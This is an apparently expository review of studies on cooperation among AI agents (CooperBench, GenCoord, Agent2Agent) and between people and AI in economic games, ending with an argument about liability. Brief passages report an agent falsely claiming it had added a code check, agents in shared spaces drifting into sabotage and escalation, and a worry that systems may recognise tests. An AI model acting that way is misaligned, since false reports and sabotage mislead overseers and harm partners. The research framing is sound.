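Real work requires agents to agree on much more than a label. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected some of the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Khatua and colleagues then merged the two copies and counted the task as a success only if both features worked. For comparison, they also asked a single agent to add both features.

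| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. On a sample of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The set-up also explains part of the gap, because human programmers can normally see each other's code and these agents couldn't. But unfamiliarity can't explain all of it, because both agents in a pair ran on the same model and could send each other any message.

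The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate, because the messages mostly settled where each agent would work. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed what values their code should use, and the result failed. The most useful messages came early. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs ended in conflicting edits, compared with 51% otherwise.

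Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out what went wrong. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't there. The other 26% were failures of communication, such as a question that nobody answered. The largest group gives some support to the demanding view, because these agents failed to keep track of what their partner was doing. But the partner had already told them, so they didn't need to understand how it made decisions.

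In successful runs, agents tended to make promises specific enough to check. They named the exact lines each would edit, confirmed with each other who would do what, or had one agent offer complete alternative plans for the other to choose from. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents could also paste the relevant code into their messages so that partners can check their claims. The researchers found these patterns by looking at successful runs, so the explanation may be that more capable agents write both better promises and better code.

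Agents have a different problem when the people in charge give them conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that interactions between AI agents could outnumber those that involve people. In one of the company's experiments, which the link post *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* quotes, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed, and the researchers watched for four hours how they reacted to each other. The news article *When AI Agents Clash* reports that putting agents in shared spaces like this can quickly lead to sabotage and escalation.

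Having the same decision process didn't help the three agents finish incompatible jobs, and knowing exactly how the others worked wouldn't have helped either. Their best move was probably to stop and ask the people who had assigned the work.

### Promises that a program can check

If specific promises help, developers can build them into the language that agents use. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. In one task, the first agent knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, but only the second knows which of them is supposed to make it. If the second agent is supposed to make the table, the first has to hand over wooden planks. Otherwise, the first has to make the table and hand it over.

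Instead of chatting, an agent sends a short message that lists the steps it will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. The partner can accept, refuse or propose a different division of work. If the two plans fit together, software records them as a pair of commitments. Zhu and colleagues write a commitment as C(d, c, p, q), which means that d owes c the result q once condition p holds. If the second agent makes the table, the commitments are

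- C(first, second, no condition, planks handed over);
- C(second, first, planks handed over, table delivered).

The second agent owes nothing until it has the planks. The software checks the second agent's inventory for the planks and later checks that the table is in the right chest, so neither agent has to judge whether the other is sincere.

In these tests, making commitments through short messages took less time and text than ordinary dialogue, but did not make cooperation noticeably more successful. A small model trained for the task completed all 128 test tasks with either method, but the short messages cut the median time to reach a commitment from 7.1 to 2.3 seconds. A larger DeepSeek model succeeded almost every time with either method, but dialogue required 2.8 times as much text.

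Agents can also fail even when they keep their commitments. In one test, Zhu and colleagues gave the first agent false information about who was supposed to do the work. The agents made 403 commitments in 480 attempts and kept every one. In all 403 cases the finished product reached its destination, but the task counted as a failure because the wrong agent had made the product. Commitments can let an agent work with a partner whose mind it doesn't understand, but it still needs the facts that the partner was supposed to supply.

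The conditions were also unusually favourable. There were only two agents, they shared a fixed list of skills, no messages got lost, and neither agent could gain by cheating. In a game, software can check a promise by counting the planks in a chest, but many promises outside a game are harder to check.

### What agents disclose to each other

Agents from different companies rarely share a list of skills, so they need a standard way to find and instruct each other. Google released one in 2025, the Agent2Agent protocol. Its designers assume that agents are opaque, so one agent can delegate work to another without learning the other's model, instructions, tools or way of planning.

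An AI agent learns about a possible partner, such as a service that translates contracts, by reading its agent card, a file that the partner's developer publishes. When the agent sends a request, the partner can open a task, which both sides can follow until the work ends.

| Record | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Name, provider and description | Lease translator, from a translation firm |
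| Agent card | Address and login method | Where to send requests, and how to prove who is asking |
| Agent card | Skills | Translates leases from Spanish to English |
| Agent card | Accepted formats | Takes PDF files and returns text |
| Task | Status | Working, then waiting for input, then completed |
| Task | Messages | "Which of the two leases do you need?" |
| Task | Results | The translated lease |

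The card describes what the agent can do, and the task records what it has done so far, but neither shows why the agent did it. The card is also just the developer's description. A digital signature can show who issued the card, but not whether the translations are any good.

This approach resembles an argument the computer scientist Munindar Singh made in his 1998 article *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*. The leading languages for agents at the time defined messages by the sender's state of mind. For example, to inform another agent that a parcel had left the warehouse, an agent had to believe this and intend the other agent to believe it too.

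Singh objected that nobody could check whether an agent was following such a rule without looking inside it. Such an inspection might be possible if one company had built all the agents, but not if they came from competitors who kept their designs secret. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If an agent reports that the parcel has left, it is committed to the truth of that statement, whatever it believes. If the parcel is still in the warehouse, the agent has broken its commitment, and anyone with the messages and the warehouse records can show this.

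Singh's proposal gives agents standards for holding each other to what they said, much as a neighbour can complain about an unreturned ladder. This suits agents that don't understand each other, because they don't need to know why a partner said something. But they can't use the standards to predict whether a partner will keep its word, and the agents in CooperBench often failed to do what they had promised.

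Agent2Agent provides only part of what Singh wanted. It doesn't rely on private beliefs, and the task leaves a record that both sides can consult. But the status "working" doesn't commit the translator to finishing by a set time, and "completed" doesn't define what counts as a faithful translation. In Zhu and colleagues' notation, the client might want the commitment C(translator, client, lease received, faithful translation by Friday). The companies have to put such terms in the messages or in an ordinary contract.

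Agents also need a way to enforce their contracts. Contracts produced the most cooperation in CoopEval, but the game recorded each agent's actions perfectly and made the resulting payments automatically. A client's agent can easily check whether a translation arrived by Friday, but if it can't read Spanish, it will need a third party to tell it whether the translation is faithful.

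## People cooperating with AI systems

Cooperation between a person and an AI system also depends on how the person treats a partner they know to be a machine. Researchers have studied this by having people play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for money with AI partners. The players usually know nothing about how the machine decides, so researchers can see how well people can cooperate without that knowledge.

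### Exploiting machines that cooperate

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 698 people recruited online. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half of the participants played with another person and the rest with a bot, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

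Participants cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%), mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds while cooperation with the bot held steady. But people cooperated less when they believed that their partner was a bot, whether or not it was one. Cooperation with the bot was about ten percentage points lower when participants were told that it was a bot, which eliminated its advantage. The belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the next two, regardless of what the partner had done so far. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this had no effect.

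Researchers now call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found in nine experiments that people were keen to take advantage of AI partners that cooperated. The clearest example is a trust game in which the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain a decision to take the 100 points. Among Americans playing second, 75% shared the points with a human, but only 34% did so with an AI. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI.

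Understanding the AI better would not solve this problem, because a second player who knew exactly how the AI reached its decision would still face the same choice between 70 points and 100.

The penalty also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a real ten-point gap in the trust game would be easy to miss in a sample this size. Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

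It may be reasonable not to feel guilty if nobody loses anything. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines differ greatly in what happens to the machine's winnings. In some, a person collects them. In others, the researchers tell participants that nobody does, or don't say. These differences make cooperation rates hard to compare between studies.

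Whether people believe their partner is a machine may affect their cooperation more than what they are told about how the machine works. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds with each of three partners, described as a person, a program with predictable, interpretable rules, and a language model. The language model GPT-4 Turbo actually made the choices for all three. Participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed person, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the partner described as a language model.

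On average, participants cooperated no more with the interpretable program than with the language model, although 60% considered the program more reliable. This might suggest that people don't need insight into a partner to cooperate, but the researchers never revealed the program's supposed rules, so participants knew only that someone could understand it. Men cooperated less with the supposedly rule-based program than with the language model, and women cooperated more. This difference is hard to interpret because the study included only 15 men and 15 women.

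### What a conversation changes

The players in these experiments could not talk to each other before choosing. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let people chat with the language model GPT-5.2 before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with it. The 234 participants each played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI. The AI began each game with no memory of the previous ones.

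| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation at the start of each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. With chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. Cooperation with the AI was about eight points higher, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games.

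Without chat, participants often defected on an AI partner that would have kept cooperating. The AI opened with cooperation in at least 98% of these games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. Defecting was usually a mistake, because over an average game of five rounds, steady cooperation earned about 150 points, while always defecting against an AI that retaliated would earn about 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each later one).

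These participants needed some reason to expect cooperation, but not a strong one. Permanent retaliation earns a player more than constant defection if the chance that the partner has also chosen permanent retaliation is above 27%. Participants could get that much confidence from a short conversation or, more slowly, from experience. Without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and in 52% in the last three. In both cases, participants relied on what the AI said or did and learned nothing about how GPT-5.2 works.

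Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point to the cooperation rate. It added about eleven points in an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which humans played each other for the same payoffs. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and the AI rarely defected.

People also seemed to play differently with the AI than with a human. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat with a human, and 15% cooperated unconditionally. With the AI, the estimates were 0% and 40%. This is weak evidence that people were less guarded with the AI, because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected. Only 16% of rounds with this AI came after a defection, so players who were ready to retaliate rarely had reason to.

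Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. However, these figures combine people's messages with the AI's. When chat was available before every round, people made threats in only about 14 (1.6%) of the 849 conversations in which they wrote something. Most of the 108 threats that a defection tested must therefore have come from the AI, which reliably kept its promises but often did not carry out its threats.

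The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the other two played in Birmingham. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 with another person. These differences probably don't explain a rise of 35 points, but they could explain some of the eight-point gap between the AI and human partners.

Conversation alone doesn't always remove the machine penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged two messages with that partner before choosing. Some played with other people, and some with agents based on GPT-4 that were instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents aimed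 only to raise their own score, and fair agents balanced their own interest with the common interest while slightly favouring their own.

When participants knew what kind of partner they had, they cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents. They also cooperated less with cooperative agents, even though these always kept their promises and fair agents sometimes broke theirs.

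The results probably differ from Anwar and Georgalos's because these participants never met the same partner twice. Someone who agreed to cooperate with a cooperative agent and then defected gained points and faced no retaliation. This explains why people exploited the cooperative agents, but not why they treated the fair agents better, since defecting against those also earned more points. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to cooperate with partners who stand up for themselves, but this remains a guess because they didn't vary promise-breaking on its own.

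All three types of agent often reached agreements to cooperate, so participants could learn little from an agreement about which type they had met. They could learn more from what the agents did over the ten rounds. Participants who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, and such estimates were the best predictor of whether a participant had cooperated. But the researchers asked for the estimates after the games, so participants may have assumed that others had behaved as they themselves had.

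### Groups that include a machine

People often deal with AI systems as members of a group, where it is harder to see who did what. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied this with 236 participants in a public goods game. Each group had three people and a program, introduced as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a member who put in 100 tokens got only 37.5 of them back. The program contributed everything, nothing, or the group's average from the round before. Participants saw only the group's total.

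Average contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. The label changed average contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out an effect of five tokens or more. People gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round. The label also had no detectable effect on how people played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

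This is good evidence that people can follow a group's behaviour without knowing much about its members. It is weaker evidence that they treat machines and people alike, because participants couldn't withhold tokens from the AI without also withholding them from two people. They also couldn't see the AI's individual contributions, and whether it gave everything or nothing made no significant difference. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the result may not hold when people can identify what the AI did, or when most of the group are machines.

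Labelling a partner as human or AI doesn't always affect cooperation between two players either. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 402 people. Mutzner and colleagues note that cooperation in this experiment did not differ significantly between partners labelled human and those labelled AI.

In a coordination game, the AI also has to anticipate what the person will do. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did well in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games such as Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers prompted it to consider the other player before choosing. Considering the partner's likely behaviour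 therefore helps, even though it is far from understanding how the partner decides.

### Whether the human pattern carries over

These experiments show that people can cooperate with an AI they don't understand, at least in short games for small sums. A defender of the demanding view can reply that people cooperate without understanding each other only because they are so alike. They have similar bodies, most grew up among other people, and all can suffer if others punish them, so much of what a person knows about people in general applies to a stranger too. An AI system may share none of these traits with its partner.

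Having similar bodies helps partners predict each other most when the work is physical. A woman holding one end of a beam can judge from the ache in her own arms how long the man at the other end will last. She can't use that ache to judge how long a robot's battery will last.

Upbringing is a less clear case, because language models learn many human conventions from text. But the resemblance to people can be shallow. Wang and colleagues gave the same model different descriptions of its character, and it always kept its promises under one but often broke them under another. Nobody can change a human colleague's character overnight by rewriting a hidden description. Experience with one AI agent may therefore reveal little about another that runs on the same model, or even about the same agent after its instructions change.

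The most serious difference is in exposure to sanctions, because retaliation and contracts work only on a partner with something to lose. A person who cheats may lose money, friends or a job, but the points in Anwar and Georgalos's games were worth nothing to GPT-5.2. Its training and instructions led it to respond to defection much as a tit-for-tat player would. If its developer changed either, no incentive would keep its behaviour the same. A system's good record in tests is also weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere if, as Duclaux and colleagues fear, it can recognise a test.

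This objection shows that people have fewer reasons to expect an AI system's good behaviour to continue, especially when the situation changes, but not that they can't cooperate with it. Something else has to replace the assurance that people get from being alike.

### A third party to assign the risk

Codreanu (2026) argues in *Cooperation After the Algorithm* that institutions have to provide this assurance. The main example is the American court case Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer relied on material that a language model had made up. The model had seemed helpful, but only the lawyer could face punishment. Codreanu concludes that stable cooperation between people and AI is "impossible" unless institutions distribute the residual risk, meaning the losses that can still occur after the AI has contributed.

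The argument rests on a condition for when it is worth relying on an AI:

value of information − cost of interaction − residual liability > 0.

- The value of information is what the user expects to gain from the AI's answer. It depends on the task, on how the AI behaves, and on the quality of governance, g, which includes rules, monitoring and ways to correct mistakes.
- The cost of interaction is the user's time and effort.
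- Residual liability is the loss that people can still expect to bear if the AI is wrong. It depends on the accountability regime, Λ, which is the set of rules that decides who pays.

Codreanu argues that better governance makes an AI's answers more valuable and reduces liability, so relying on the AI can become worthwhile once governance exceeds a minimum level, g\*. At present, Codreanu says, the rules leave nearly all the risk with users and their institutions, so the net value of relying on the AI is still negative for many important tasks.

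Suppose an AI's answer to a research question is worth $100 to a lawyer, and using the AI takes $20 worth of her time. One answer in ten includes a court case that doesn't exist, which would cost her $1,000 in penalties. Her expected penalty is then $100 per answer, so the net value of using the AI is 100 − 20 − 100, or −$20, and she shouldn't use it.

But she could check the answers herself. If checking costs $30 and catches nine errors in ten, her expected liability falls to $10 and the total rises to $40. She can then rely on the AI even though nobody shares her risk. Codreanu does say that users who check answers raise the level of governance around them. If her own checking counts as governance, the conclusion is true almost by definition, but the governance no longer has to come from a third party.

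Sharing the risk may not help by itself. Suppose she can't check the answers, and a new rule makes the AI company pay half of any penalty. Her expected liability falls to $50, so using the AI now gains her $30. But the company expects to lose $50, so together they still lose $20 on average each time she uses it. The rule helps only if it leads the company to reduce errors.

Making the company pay for losses can also do harm. If the lawyer can check the answers, checking costs $30 per answer and cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10. When she bears the whole loss, checking saves her $90, so it is worthwhile. But if the company has to pay more than two thirds of the loss, checking saves her less than $30, so she stops. The expected loss to the two of them then rises to $100 per answer, unless the company improves its product.

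The minimum level of governance is also uncertain, because Codreanu's formula assumes that the cost of interaction doesn't depend on governance. The proposed safeguards include delays and extra verification steps, which take time. If they add more to the cost of interaction than they save elsewhere, better governance makes the AI less worthwhile, and there may be no level at which the total becomes positive.

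The condition covers only whether a user gains on average from relying on the AI, not whether the relationship will last. A lawyer who keeps finding errors can switch to another company's AI, and the prospect of losing her business gives the first company a reason to improve even if no third party intervenes.

The experiments also count against the word "impossible". Anwar and Georgalos's participants received no compensation when the AI defected, yet they cooperated with it in 84% of rounds after a single conversation at the start of each game. The laboratory was a kind of institution, since it enforced the rules and paid the winnings, but it took on none of the risk.

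Rules can also support cooperation without settling who is liable. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 2,000 people playing a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but only the two together removed the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. Players decided when to use these powers, but the experimenters had to provide them.

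Codreanu's conclusion is much more convincing for rare, serious errors that people discover late. A user can't learn from experience if the first serious error ends her career, and threatening to switch companies doesn't help if she won't discover the error for years. A court can't punish a language model, but it can make the company behind it pay damages, which gives the company the incentive that the model lacks. The court needs evidence of what happened, so Codreanu proposes keeping records of prompts and answers that nobody can alter. Without them, a client who finds an invented case two years later may be unable to show whether it came from the model or from the lawyer.
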